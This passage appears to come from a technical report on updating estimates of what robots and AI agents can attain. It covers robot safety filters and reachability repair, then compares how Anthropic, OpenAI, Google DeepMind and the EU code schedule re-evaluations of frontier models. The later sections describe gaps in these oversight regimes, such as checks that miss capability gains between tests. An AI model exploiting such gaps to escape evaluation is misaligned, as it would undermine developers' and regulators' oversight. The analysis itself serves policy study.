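The safety value can also be badly wrong when the error in a single prediction is small. The earlier robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If its brakes now work only half as well, it needs 4 metres, but its predictions stay correct as long as it drives at a constant speed. If it starts braking 3 metres from the wall, it can no longer avoid a crash, yet after a tenth of a second its speed is only 0.05 metres per second higher than predicted. Within a radius of 0.05 around the robot's state, measured in metres and metres per second, the lowest stored safety value is about 0.9,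 while the true value is $-1$. The filter could therefore cover every prediction error and still rate the robot as safe.

The proof assumes that new runs are statistically similar to the calibration runs. A slippery floor can break this assumption if the calibration runs were on a dry one. The result for adaptive conformal inference without a cap holds for any sequence of errors, but the result with the cap requires the assumption. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and does not guarantee safety.

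### Blocked paths and new shortcuts

All the signals so far come from the agent's own actions, so they can miss changes in the results of actions it doesn't take. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto illustrate this with two mazes in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent uses an algorithm called Dyna-Q, which learns from both real and simulated steps. The simulated steps come from a model that records what each action did when the agent last tried it.

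In the first maze, the agent learns a short route around one end of a barrier. After 1,000 steps, the experimenters close that route and open a longer one at the other end. The agent runs into the barrier, updates its model, and finds the new route after wandering for a while.

In the second maze, the agent starts with the longer route. After 3,000 steps, the experimenters open a shortcut and leave the old route as it was. Dyna-Q never finds the shortcut. The old route still works, and the model still contains a wall where the opening is, so simulated steps give the agent no reason to go there.

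Occasional random actions rarely solve this problem, because finding a shortcut can take several unusual steps in a row. An agent that has four actions and picks one at random 10 per cent of the time takes any particular non-preferred action 2.5 per cent of the time. The chance that it takes five specific non-preferred actions in a row is about one in 100 million.

Sutton and Barto's remedy, Dyna-Q+, adds a bonus to the reward in simulated steps. If the agent hasn't tried an action in a state for $\tau$ real steps, the simulated reward is

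$$r+\kappa\sqrt{\tau},$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant. With $\kappa=0.001$, the bonus is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.2 after 40,000. Because the bonus is part of the simulation, the agent can plan a long trip to a place it has neglected, and this is how it finds the shortcut. Like the age-based sampling used in some training curricula, the bonus depends only on how old a record is. The agent therefore keeps making detours even if nothing ever changes, and some of the actions it retries may be dangerous.

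The reward trigger described earlier has the same weakness. Nonaka and colleagues say it wouldn't detect a change that doesn't reduce the agent's rate of reward. The slot-machine simulations offer some further evidence. Each run had about ten changes. When the payouts of a random number of machines changed by 0.1 to 0.4, the three quick detectors declared between eight and nine changes on average. When the worst machine became the best and the others stayed the same, they declared between one and four on average, but those changes were also much smaller, which probably explains a good part of the difference.

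Signals from experience therefore detect shrinkage better than growth, with exceptions in both directions. If an action the agent already takes starts to yield 20 instead of 10, the agent's predictions will be wrong, and a trigger that reacts to errors of either sign will detect the growth. If someone locks a door that the robot never uses, the rooms behind it leave the set without triggering a signal. Undetected growth can be worse than a missed opportunity because, as noted earlier, new tools can undermine an aspiration planner's safeguards.

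The owner can cover some of these gaps by testing goals that the agent has no reason to attempt. If a tenth of the goals on an old list have become unattainable, and one trial is enough to show whether a goal is attainable, 22 randomly chosen goals have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one that no longer is. To find newly attainable goals, the owner would have to test goals that are not on the list, and there may be far too many of those to sample well. Deliberate changes are easier to handle, because whoever installs a new tool or loads a new checkpoint knows the date and can order a new estimate that day.

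For everything else, it makes sense to combine a trigger with a schedule, as Nonaka and colleagues suggest for restarts. The schedule is then needed only for changes that the trigger misses. Suppose the trigger in the parcel example misses a quarter of the jumps. The undetected drift is then 0.025 parcels a day instead of 0.1, so the period formula gives 40 days instead of 20. Using both would cost about 7.4 euros a day, compared with 10 for the schedule alone. If the trigger misses most of the jumps, adding it hardly lengthens the period.

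### Recalibrating after a change to the filter

Acting on a signal changes the agent's behaviour, which can make the signal's own calibration outdated. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. A trained policy chooses how hard to accelerate or brake. A filter predicts the result and corrects the action if the car would come within a certain margin of breaking the safety limits. The margin was set at roughly the 90th percentile of the prediction errors in 500 recorded steps.

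Such a margin covers about 90 per cent of single steps under similar conditions, but the test episodes lasted up to 500 steps. If errors were independent, almost no 500-step episode would stay within the margin throughout. An engineer could instead record the largest error in each of many episodes and set the margin to cover 90 per cent of these. But the larger margin makes the filter brake earlier and more often, which changes the car's speeds and distances, so the largest error in an episode may no longer follow the same distribution.

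In a made-up case, the engineer records episodes with a margin of 0.1, finds that the largest error is below 0.3 in 90 per cent of them, and raises the margin to 0.3. The larger margin causes extra braking, which raises the error bound for 90 per cent of episodes to 0.4, so the new margin is too small. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a filter that has changed in this way needs fresh calibration or a separate bound on how much its behaviour has changed. The engineer can raise the margin again, but has to record new episodes each time, and the process may never settle.

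A margin that adapts during the drive avoids some of this work, though its advantage isn't clear. In 2,400 simulated episodes, an adaptive margin kept 94.3 per cent safe, compared with 88.9 per cent for a fixed margin based on the original 500 steps. But in a separate test of 180 episodes, a fixed margin chosen using development data kept 162 safe and the adaptive one kept 158, a difference small enough to be chance. A filter that doesn't adapt, but requires every action to be safe under eight different models of the car, did best in the main comparison, with 99 per cent.

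Cao and Bansal's filter has the same calibration problem, because its interventions can lead to recovery movements that are missing from the calibration runs. In event-triggered learning, the machines deal with this problem by discarding the old record of intervals and computing a new expected average after they learn a new model.

An owner who re-estimates a robot's reachable set should also reassess any trigger that depends on the robot's normal behaviour. Suppose a new estimate shows that the tunnel has become unreliable, and the robot stops using it. A trigger that relied on failed trips to detect changes in the tunnel will get no more data from there. If someone then repairs the tunnel, the robot is like the agent in the second maze, and only a scheduled test or a deliberate trip through the tunnel will show that it works again.

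## Can an old set be updated instead of computed afresh?

Engineers can avoid starting again by computing sets for many conditions in advance, by repairing the old set, or by correcting the model and rerunning the analysis. These methods save effort only if a fresh computation is slow, and for small systems it can now be fast.

### Why a fresh computation can be slow

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the standard way to compute a safety value function, uses a grid of states. The value at each grid point starts as that state's distance to failure. The solver then works backwards in time and lowers the value wherever even the best control can't keep the system from getting closer to failure.

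Every extra state variable multiplies the number of grid points. With 31 values per variable, four variables need about 920,000 points, six need 890 million and seven need 28 billion. At four bytes per point, the seven-variable grid takes up 110 gigabytes. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, put the practical limit at six variables. An arm with seven joints has 14, a position and a speed for each joint.

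Below that limit, computers can now compute sets much faster. According to Weekly and Bayen (2026, *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*), robotics researchers have typically spent minutes to hours computing each set and then used it as a fixed table. Their program, running on a workstation's graphics processor, solves a pursuit problem with three variables in 9 milliseconds and one with four variables in 16 milliseconds. A robot could therefore compute a new set at every control step.

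The computation gets much slower with more than four variables. If each grid point took the same time, five variables would take half a second, six would take 15 seconds and seven would take eight minutes. The real times would be longer, because each point needs more work when there are more variables.

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network trained to satisfy the same equation at sampled states, so it can handle more variables. But Jang and Xiao say that training takes minutes to hours for each arrangement of obstacles, which is too slow for a robot whose surroundings keep changing.

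### Computing a family of sets in advance

When people know which quantities are likely to change, they can compute the set for every value of those quantities beforehand. For example, if the delivery robot gets through its tunnel with probability $q$, the depot's feasibility set is $[4q,10]$, so the robot can work out the new set from $q$ without any planning. The formula doesn't cover a closed main road, which would need its own parameter. With ten roads that may each be open or closed, there would be 1,024 combinations to cover.

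Borquez and colleagues do this for safety value functions. They treat each changeable quantity $\beta$ as an extra state variable that stays constant during a run, and train one DeepReach network to compute $V(x,t;\beta)$ for every value of $\beta$. When $\beta$ changes, the robot passes the new value to the network and gets the safety value for the new conditions.

The main example is a simulated chase between two vehicles, both travelling at 0.75 metres per second. They collide if they come within 0.25 metres of each other. The evader can turn at up to 5 radians per second and the pursuer at up to 3. A fault then temporarily cuts the evader's limit to 2.5. The radius of its tightest turn grows from 0.15 metres to 0.30, while the pursuer's stays at 0.25, so the evader can no longer turn more tightly than the pursuer.

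At the moment of the fault, the evader is already in the unsafe set for the reduced turning rate. If it switches to that set, it starts evading at once and delays the collision for as long as it can. By the time its steering recovers, it is just outside the unsafe set for the full turning rate, and it narrowly escapes. An evader that keeps the old set continues towards its goal in the north, because its position is still outside that set. It starts evading too late, and the vehicles collide.

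The new set therefore didn't make the evader safe. It bought time, and the escape also depended on the steering recovering soon enough.

Training took 75 minutes, hardly longer than for a single fixed turning rate. The same method worked with more variables. A simulated rocket with six state variables landed on a drifting platform because its network also took the platform's position as an input, while a rocket controlled as if the platform were fixed missed it. Another network covered three vehicles and three changeable collision distances, 12 variables in all.

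The family covers only changes that somebody foresaw and that the robot can measure. The sets shown for the chase cover turning limits from 2.5 to 5.5 radians per second, so they would not cover a fall to 2. But a well-chosen index can cover changes whose causes nobody foresaw. In another simulation by Borquez and colleagues, a robot predicts where a pedestrian could go, and the index is its confidence that the pedestrian is walking straight to a known goal. When the pedestrian swerves around an obstacle missing from the robot's map, the confidence drops, the predicted set grows and the robot keeps its distance.

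### Errors in a learned family

Borquez and colleagues give no formal guarantee for their sets. Jang and Xiao prove that, in problems without disturbances, such a network can satisfy the usual equation almost everywhere and still give values that are too high, but never values that are too low. Any remaining error of this kind can therefore be dangerous, because it makes states seem safer than they are.

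They train their own network on two inequalities instead. The network's value must never exceed the distance to the nearest obstacle, and wherever the value is positive, some control must keep it from decreasing. A function that meets both conditions can't rate an unsafe state as safe. Training then enlarges the set of states rated safe as far as the conditions allow.

Training only penalises violations of the second condition, so the finished network may still violate it. In tests on a simulated car, however, it was the only method that had almost no collisions and also a safe set about as large as those of networks trained separately for each scene. It can handle round obstacles in any arrangement and takes only milliseconds to prepare for a new arrangement. But it assumes that the car's dynamics stay the same, so it would need to be retrained if the brakes wore down.

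### New constraints at run time

People may also change their minds about what counts as a failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user show a robot arm a picture of an outcome to avoid, such as sweets swept into a particular corner of a table. The next user can forbid a different corner without retraining the robot.

The system compares the present scene with the picture. Comparing a network's raw internal representations works badly, because two scenes can look alike for reasons unrelated to the failure. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small extra network on labelled examples, so that scenes count as similar when the objects are in similar places. They use further labelled pairs to set how close a scene must be to the picture to count as a failure. During training, any image in the robot's data can serve as the forbidden one, which prepares the safety value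 function for many possible requests.

In a simulated driving task, the filter kept the car out of the forbidden region in 92.4 per cent of runs that began from safe states. A filter trained for one fixed region did so in 90.8 per cent, so the flexibility did not visibly reduce safety. Without the extra network, the flexible filter's success rate fell to 83.6 per cent.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the system on a real robot arm with three fixed filters, each trained for a different region of the table. When given a picture of a region between two of these, the system flagged the danger there, but none of the fixed filters did. The picture of the forbidden region still has to resemble images from training. The method also changes only the definition of failure, so it doesn't help if the arm itself starts to behave differently.

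### Repairing the old value function

When a change lies outside any prepared family, the old value function may still be a good place to start. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, present two algorithms, refineCBF and HJ-Patch, that repair a function while the robot is moving. (CBF stands for control barrier function, a kind of safety value function that a controller can use to correct unsafe actions.)

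refineCBF repeats one update at every grid point:

$$h_{k+1}(x)=\min\bigl\{\ell(x),\;h_k(x)+\Delta\,L^*h_k(x)\bigr\}.$$

Here $h_k$ is the current value function, $\ell(x)$ is the distance to failure and $\Delta$ is a time step. $L^*h_k(x)$ is the rate at which the value changes when the robot chooses its best control and the disturbance is as bad as possible. The update lowers the value if it would fall even under the best control, and raises it, up to the limit $\ell(x)$, if the robot can make it rise. A new obstacle changes $\ell$, while weaker brakes or stronger wind change $L^*$.

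The earlier robot with half-strength brakes is 3 metres from a wall, where the stored value is 1 and the correct value is $-1$. Even under full braking, the old value falls at 1 metre per second, so one update with a time step of 0.1 seconds lowers it to 0.9. The value drops below zero at the 12th update and settles near $-1$ after about 40 updates.

If the updates converge, the final set is safe, meaning that the robot can avoid failure indefinitely from every state in it. Tonkens and colleagues can't say how long convergence will take. Before the updates converge, refineCBF may add unsafe states to the set, because an update can raise values as well as lower them. Once the set becomes safe, though, it stays safe through all later updates in the same conditions.

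A more cautious version, SafeAdapt-refineCBF, first allows only reductions:

$$h_{k+1}(x)=h_k(x)+\Delta\min\{0,\,L^*h_k(x)\}.$$

The algorithm shrinks the set until it is safe, and only then switches to the first rule and lets the set grow. The number of states wrongly rated as safe therefore never increases during a repair.

HJ-Patch also only lowers values, and it saves time by working near the edge of the safe set. After each round, it keeps the points whose values fell, adds their neighbours, and drops any that are no longer near the edge. When no points remain, it has found the largest safe part of the set it started with. It can't add anything to that starting set, so if someone removes an obstacle, the result still excludes the space the obstacle occupied, whereas refineCBF can add that space back.

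### Is the robot safe during the repair?

Improving the safe set with every update doesn't protect a robot that is already outside it. Tonkens and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden change can make the robot's current state unsafe. They suggest sending the robot towards the nearest state still in the set, but it may not get there in time.

Even a robot that could still stop in time may not get the correct value soon enough. If the same robot is 5 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second when its brakes weaken, it must start braking within half a second, when it is 4 metres away. In Tonkens and colleagues' hardware tests, each update covered 0.1 seconds and the computer completed two to five updates per second. At that rate, it would complete at most two updates in the half second, so the stored value at 4 metres would still be about 1.8 instead of the correct value of zero.

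The algorithms still did well in the tests, partly because most changes affected only part of the robot's surroundings. The table shows the hardware results for refineCBF. The comparison robot used the same algorithm but received no information about the change.

| Robot and change | With updates | Without information about the change |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, falling block closes its path | Reached the goal, with consistent results over 5 trials | Hit the block |
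| Quadcopter, obstacle hidden behind another | Safe in 10 of 10 trials | Collided every time |
| Quadcopter, fan blowing in a narrow passage | Safe in 9 of 10 trials | Hit the wall every time |

In the test with the hidden obstacle, the function converged again in under two seconds. In the fan test, Tonkens and colleagues used the cautious version. They suspect that uneven wind caused the one failure.

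The method as a whole would probably perform worse in practice than in these experiments. A motion-capture system tracked the robots, and the experimenters simulated the sensors that detected the changes. They had also measured the wind's strength at different fan speeds beforehand, so the quadcopter didn't have to estimate it. Outside a laboratory, that estimation could be the slowest part of an update.

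Tonkens and colleagues tested HJ-Patch only in simulation, on a wheeled robot that discovered obstacles as it drove. With HJ-Patch running on an ordinary processor, the robot avoided collisions in 9 of 10 runs, while refineCBF needed a graphics processor to run fast enough. Computing each new set from scratch took too long, and the robot crashed. The robot has four state variables, so a solver as fast as Weekly and Bayen's might have made computing from scratch practical, although the two studies used different problems and hardware.

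Combining safety functions computed for separate obstacles can make unsafe states look safe. Derajić notes that engineers can compute one safety function for a robot and a single obstacle, reuse it for every similar obstacle, and combine the results as the robot drives. In the same simulation, Tonkens and colleagues combined the separate values by taking the lowest one at each state. This marked some states between two obstacles as safe because the robot could avoid either obstacle alone, even though it couldn't avoid both.

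Repair can also help when the safe set grows. In another simulation, a quadcopter had to reach a goal behind an obstacle, but its safety rule allowed it to fly only in space it had already seen. refineCBF extended the safe set as the camera revealed more free space, and the quadcopter reached its goal. A filter that relied on one fixed emergency manoeuvre kept the quadcopter safe but left it stuck.

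### Updating the model and rerunning the analysis

Both approaches so far require knowing what has changed. Often people have only measurements showing that the system no longer behaves as it did. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) uses these measurements to correct the model, then computes the reachable set from it.

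Their models predict a range of behaviour instead of a single course of events. The equations contain uncertain terms, and an uncertainty set $\mathcal{W}$ limits how large those terms can be. Lützow and colleagues choose $\mathcal{W}$ so that every measured run falls within the predicted range, while keeping the range as narrow as they can. They call such a model reachset-conformant. After a change, they usually keep the equations and replace only $\mathcal{W}$ with a new set $\mathcal{W}'$, subject to

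$$\mathcal{W}'\supseteq\lambda\mathcal{W},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

The right $\lambda$ depends on whether the system has changed. If it hasn't, $\lambda=1$ and new data can only enlarge the uncertainty set. Every old measurement still shows something the system can do, so the set should still cover it. If somebody has modified the system, an old measurement may show behaviour that is no longer possible. A value below 1 then lets the set shrink and stop covering old data, though it must still cover all the new data. At $\lambda=0$, the engineers ignore the old data and compute the set afresh.

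If there are no measurements yet, engineers can enlarge $\mathcal{W}$ by a margin based on their judgement. This gives a quick and cautious check, but no statistical guarantee.

Lützow and colleagues tried the update on a car brake after doubling a setting in its pressure controller. The old model didn't fully cover the faster rise in pressure between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into braking. They had only one new test, so they set $\lambda=0.99$ to keep most of the old information. The update raised the limit on the uncertainty in how strongly the pressure responds from 1.30 to 1.71 and the limit on the torque error from 0.27 to 0.73, and the updated range then contained the whole test.

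With $\lambda=0.99$, the set can grow immediately, but each update can shrink it by at most 1 per cent, so halving it would take at least 69 updates. If the modification had made the brake more predictable, the model would have remained too conservative for a long time.

A single new test also says little about the next one. With $p$ fitted limits and $n$ comparable tests, the expected probability that the model covers a new test is at least

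$$1-\frac{p}{n+1}.$$

The brake model has six limits, so a guarantee of 95 per cent would need 119 tests. The six tests behind the original model support a guarantee of only 14 per cent. Lützow and colleagues say that a useful guarantee would need many more tests.

Modelling each component separately can save work. If each model covers the behaviour of its component, the connected models cover the whole system, so when one component changes, only that component needs new tests. A product with five components, each available in four versions, needs 20 component models instead of 1,024 models of complete products. However, the combined predictions are usually wider than those of a model fitted to the whole product.

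A larger uncertainty set makes a safety check more cautious, but it doesn't mean that an agent can attain more. Suppose a robot can deliver 8 to 10 parcels on a route, depending on traffic, and new data widen this range to between 6 and 11. The robot might now deliver 11, but the number it is guaranteed to deliver has dropped from 8 to 6.

### Cost, coverage and safety compared

The table compares the three approaches, assuming that the agent or its owner has already noticed the change.

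| | Family of sets | Repair | Model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before the change | High: 75 minutes of training for the chase | Low: any rough value function will do | High: repeated tests of the system |
| Work after the change | One pass through a network | Seconds, with up to four state variables | New tests, a short calculation and a new analysis |
| Changes covered | Quantities chosen in advance | New obstacles, control limits and disturbances, if the robot can describe them | Any change that shows up in the measurements |
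| Safety during the update | Almost no wait, but the network may be wrong | No guarantee | No statistical guarantee until there are enough new tests |

For a robot that can't stop, the family of sets is the best choice when it covers the change, because the new values are available immediately. Repair covers more kinds of change but takes longer. The two should work well together, since a robot could start the repair from the family member closest to the new conditions. Tonkens and colleagues suggest combining their method with learned value functions of this kind, but haven't yet done so.

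The model update suits products that can stay out of service until the tests are complete. It is also the only one of the three that its developers tried on a change to the controller itself, so it is the closest to what happens when an agent loads a new checkpoint. The other two update best-case sets, which training doesn't affect. However, a brake controller with one altered setting is much simpler than a retrained neural network, and none of these studies updates a list of goals that a learning agent can attain.

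Once failure is unavoidable, no update to the set can help the agent, not even a quick one such as trimming the old set by a proven margin. The agent has to leave room for the change before it happens. A robot that might lose half its braking strength can stay 4 metres from the wall, rather than 2 metres, when moving at 2 metres per second, or slow to 1.7 metres per second by the time it is 3 metres away. The evader in the chase could stay outside the unsafe set for the reduced turning rate while its steering still works. This protects the agent if a fault occurs, but makes it slower or its route less direct even if no fault occurs.

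## What re-evaluation intervals have AI developers and regulators adopted?

The companies that build the most capable language models run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do certain dangerous things, such as help a beginner make a biological weapon. We can treat these evaluations as coarse estimates of a model's reachable set, the outcomes it can attain. They cover only a few outcomes and usually end in a judgement about whether the model has passed some threshold.

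A test on its own gives an inner estimate, because a failure may only be the result of a poor prompt or harness. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, therefore treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. But a developer who wants to release a model has to argue that the model cannot attain some outcome, which requires an outer estimate.

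METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists 12 policies with rules for updating the policy itself, but only nine that cover how often to evaluate the models.

### What starts a new evaluation

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish their own rules. The current versions are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's framework of April 2025, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

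In the European Union, the AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. This threshold does not determine when models must be tested again. The drafters of the safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

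A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), calls for evaluation throughout a model's life cycle. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises the sequence as lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points", a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and monitoring afterwards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to meet the code, sets specific rules for doing this. They appear in the last column of the table and are one company's way of applying the code.

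| What has happened | Anthropic | OpenAI, own policy | Google DeepMind | OpenAI, under the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time has passed | New risk report every 3 to 6 months | No interval | No fixed interval | Decision every 6 months on whether to update the model's report |
| More training compute | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Further fine-tuning | New analysis if the model is significantly more capable or riskier than those already analysed | New evaluation if capability rises unexpectedly and significantly | Check after a post-training run, then a full assessment if the gain could undermine the safety case | Update if capabilities change materially |
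| New tools or access | Not listed | New evaluation for fine-tuning access, released weights or major features, if the old report no longer applies | Not listed | Update if new uses or integrations materially raise risk |
| An incident | Not listed | Review of safeguards if they seem to be failing | Informs further analysis | Update after a serious incident, if it undermines the case for accepting the risk |

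Only two columns contain a calendar interval, and neither clearly requires new tests when the interval ends. Anthropic must publish a report covering all its public models and its riskiest internal ones, but the policy doesn't specify how recent the underlying tests must be. OpenAI must decide whether its report on a model needs an update. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

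The first of these exceptions is circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether its capabilities have changed. OpenAI describes lighter evaluations that could detect a change, but says only that it "may" run them. Its older policy has the same problem with fine-tuned models. A model that OpenAI fine-tunes from one below the "High" risk threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have risen significantly.

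Google DeepMind handles this better than the others because it uses a quick check to decide whether to run a full assessment. After a post-training run, it compares checkpoints with the last one it fully assessed, using information such as their size and their scores on general benchmarks. It may also run short versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It runs a full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine the case for accepting the model's risks.

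The general benchmarks are the weak point because a model can start solving some problems and stop solving others while its total score stays the same, as the reinforcement learning experiments showed. A post-training run could therefore add a dangerous skill without changing that score much, and Google DeepMind would notice only if it also ran the short tests.

### Why Anthropic lengthened its interval

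Anthropic used to have stricter timing rules. Its first policy, from September 2023, set a three-month interval between evaluations. Anthropic (2026) says that it finished one round three days late and that the delay gave its teams time to get better results out of the model. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly.

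In this report's terms, Anthropic accepted more staleness to reduce estimation error. The same review found a source of this error in some tests, which had left out basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or picking the best of several answers. Under the period formula given earlier, doubling the interval is right if each round of tests has become four times as expensive.

Version 2.0 also called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", even if six months' worth of post-training improvements hadn't yet accumulated. Effective compute counts both the amount of computation and how efficiently the training uses it, so tripling both makes a ninefold increase.

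A trigger based on effective compute prompts re-evaluation sooner when progress speeds up. In an example elsewhere in its policy, Anthropic supposes that effective compute grows ninefold in a year, or 81-fold if progress doubles in speed. A fourfold increase would take about 7.6 months at the slower rate, so the six-month limit would come first, but only about 3.8 months at the faster rate, so the compute trigger would. But the trigger can't detect gains from a better harness or prompt, which require no training, so it makes sense only alongside a time limit.

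Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy no longer includes the compute trigger. Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite, and the changelog doesn't give a separate reason for dropping the trigger. Anthropic now publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those already analysed, it has 30 days from then to publish one.

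This could work as well as a compute trigger if Anthropic judges quickly and correctly. But an outsider could in principle check a fourfold increase in compute against training records, whereas "significantly more capable" is much more open to dispute.

### How quickly a figure for the frontier ages

We can compare these intervals with measured progress. One common measure is the length of the tasks that the best models can complete, in terms of how long the same tasks take a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), both put the doubling time at about four months. If the doubling time is $d$ months, a figure that was correct $t$ months ago is now too low by a factor of

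$$2^{t/d}.$$

With $d=4$, a three-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 1.7 and a six-month-old one by a factor of 2.8. If the best model could manage 10-hour tasks at the last evaluation, the best model six months later can manage tasks of about 28 hours. The table also gives the factors for faster and slower progress.

| Age of the figure | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
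|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 7 months | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |

The seven-month row matters because Anthropic changed its reports in July 2026 to describe the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to add last-minute developments. If the next report comes out six months later, the information in the old one can be seven months old by then. The extra analyses fill some of this gap, but only for models that Anthropic judges to be significantly more capable or riskier.

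The same arithmetic gives a rough test of Anthropic's reason for moving from three months to six. Just before a new evaluation, the figure is too low by a factor of 2.8 on the six-month schedule and 1.7 on the three-month schedule. At that point, the six-month schedule gives a more accurate figure only if the extra time lets testers find that the model can handle tasks at least 1.7 times as long as they otherwise would. This is plausible, given how much a change of harness improved GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. But a three-day delay is weak evidence that teams needed three more months.

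None of this measures how close a model is to a particular danger. The companies define their thresholds by what a model enables people to do, and a model that can work for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as close to helping someone build a weapon.

### A released model ages differently

The four-month doubling time compares each new model with earlier ones, so it does not apply to a single released model. What that model can attain changes in jumps, and only when its environment changes or somebody fine-tunes it, gives it new tools or lets it run for longer.

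Fixed calendar intervals work poorly for a single released model but better for a company's whole range of models. If a company tests every new model before release, a report every six months mainly covers what happens between releases: use of models inside the company, small updates, and new techniques for getting better results from old models. OpenAI says it watches for such techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed".

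The owner of an agent built on someone else's model has to watch for new checkpoints released under the old name, because these may not prompt the developer to act. Google DeepMind counts checkpoints and versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run, although it does further checks on new versions. Those checks look for dangerous gains, so they might not reveal that an update has made the model worse at the owner's tasks.

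The second is a new harness. OpenAI's rule under the EU code mentions integrations into OpenAI's systems, which wouldn't obviously include a browser or a payment tool that a customer adds. OpenAI tries to allow for such additions by testing with the best harnesses available at the time. But customers may build better ones later, and only they will know when their agent started using them.

### Safety margins

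A developer can allow for capability gains between tests, instead of testing more often, by setting a warning level below the real threshold and acting as soon as a model reaches it. Google DeepMind calls such levels "alert thresholds". They are meant to show when a model might, before the next full assessment, reach a critical capability level, the point at which it could cause severe harm without safeguards.

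Suppose the dangerous threshold is a task length of $L$ hours, and the developer acts when the measured length reaches $L/m$. If tests take place every $P$ months, the frontier doubles every $d$ months, and the tests understate the true length by a factor of $e$, the margin has to satisfy

$$m\ \ge\ e\cdot 2^{P/d}.$$

If a developer tests every six months, the agent's capability doubles every four months, and tests understate that capability by a factor of 1.5, the margin must be at least a factor of 4.2. With a threshold of 40 hours, the developer should act when the agent reaches 9.4 hours on a test.

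A margin is useful because some evaluations, such as laboratory studies of whether a model helps people with biological work, are too slow and expensive to repeat every month. It also covers gains the developer has no sign of, such as a better prompt that a user finds and keeps secret. Unlike testing alone, it gives the developer time to build safeguards before they are needed.

The objection is that the size of the margin depends on guesses about the future. Suppose the doubling time in the example turns out to be three months instead of four. A model that tests just below 9.4 hours can really manage about 14 hours, and its successors pass 40 hours after four and a half months, six weeks before the next test. To prevent this, the developer would have needed a margin of 6. If the doubling time had been seven months, a margin of 2.7 would have been enough, and with a margin of 6 the developer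 would have had to apply costly safeguards to models that were still far from dangerous.

Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and a dangerous threshold. The company later found that, in one area of risk, it hadn't designed its evaluations to establish such a buffer and its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Version 2.0 of the policy replaced the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to estimate informally how further research and scaling would affect results.

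Anthropic thought the missing number posed little risk at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Even a smooth change can move many outcomes into or out of a set at once, as the earlier example with 100 rooms showed. A sixfold buffer can also run out quickly, since effective compute increases ninefold in six months in Anthropic's example of growth at double speed.

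Google DeepMind's alert thresholds have to cover the time until the next assessment, but the company has no fixed interval between assessments, so it isn't clear how much time that is. The company says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress is too fast for the current buffer. It may also change an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if it decides that the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible when the original threshold was wrong, but a company under pressure to release a model could misuse it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, criticises the policy's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

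OpenAI has avoided setting a fixed re-evaluation interval. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. It did so with Astra, then unreleased, in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its policy. After more tests, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold.

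The precaution gained OpenAI 25 days, during which it kept many research workloads on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard. A six-month re-evaluation schedule would not have helped, since the first conclusion came from tests run over just a few days. The two announcements don't show that Astra improved between them. OpenAI had gathered more evidence by the second, so its revised conclusion may be correcting an error in the earlier estimate.

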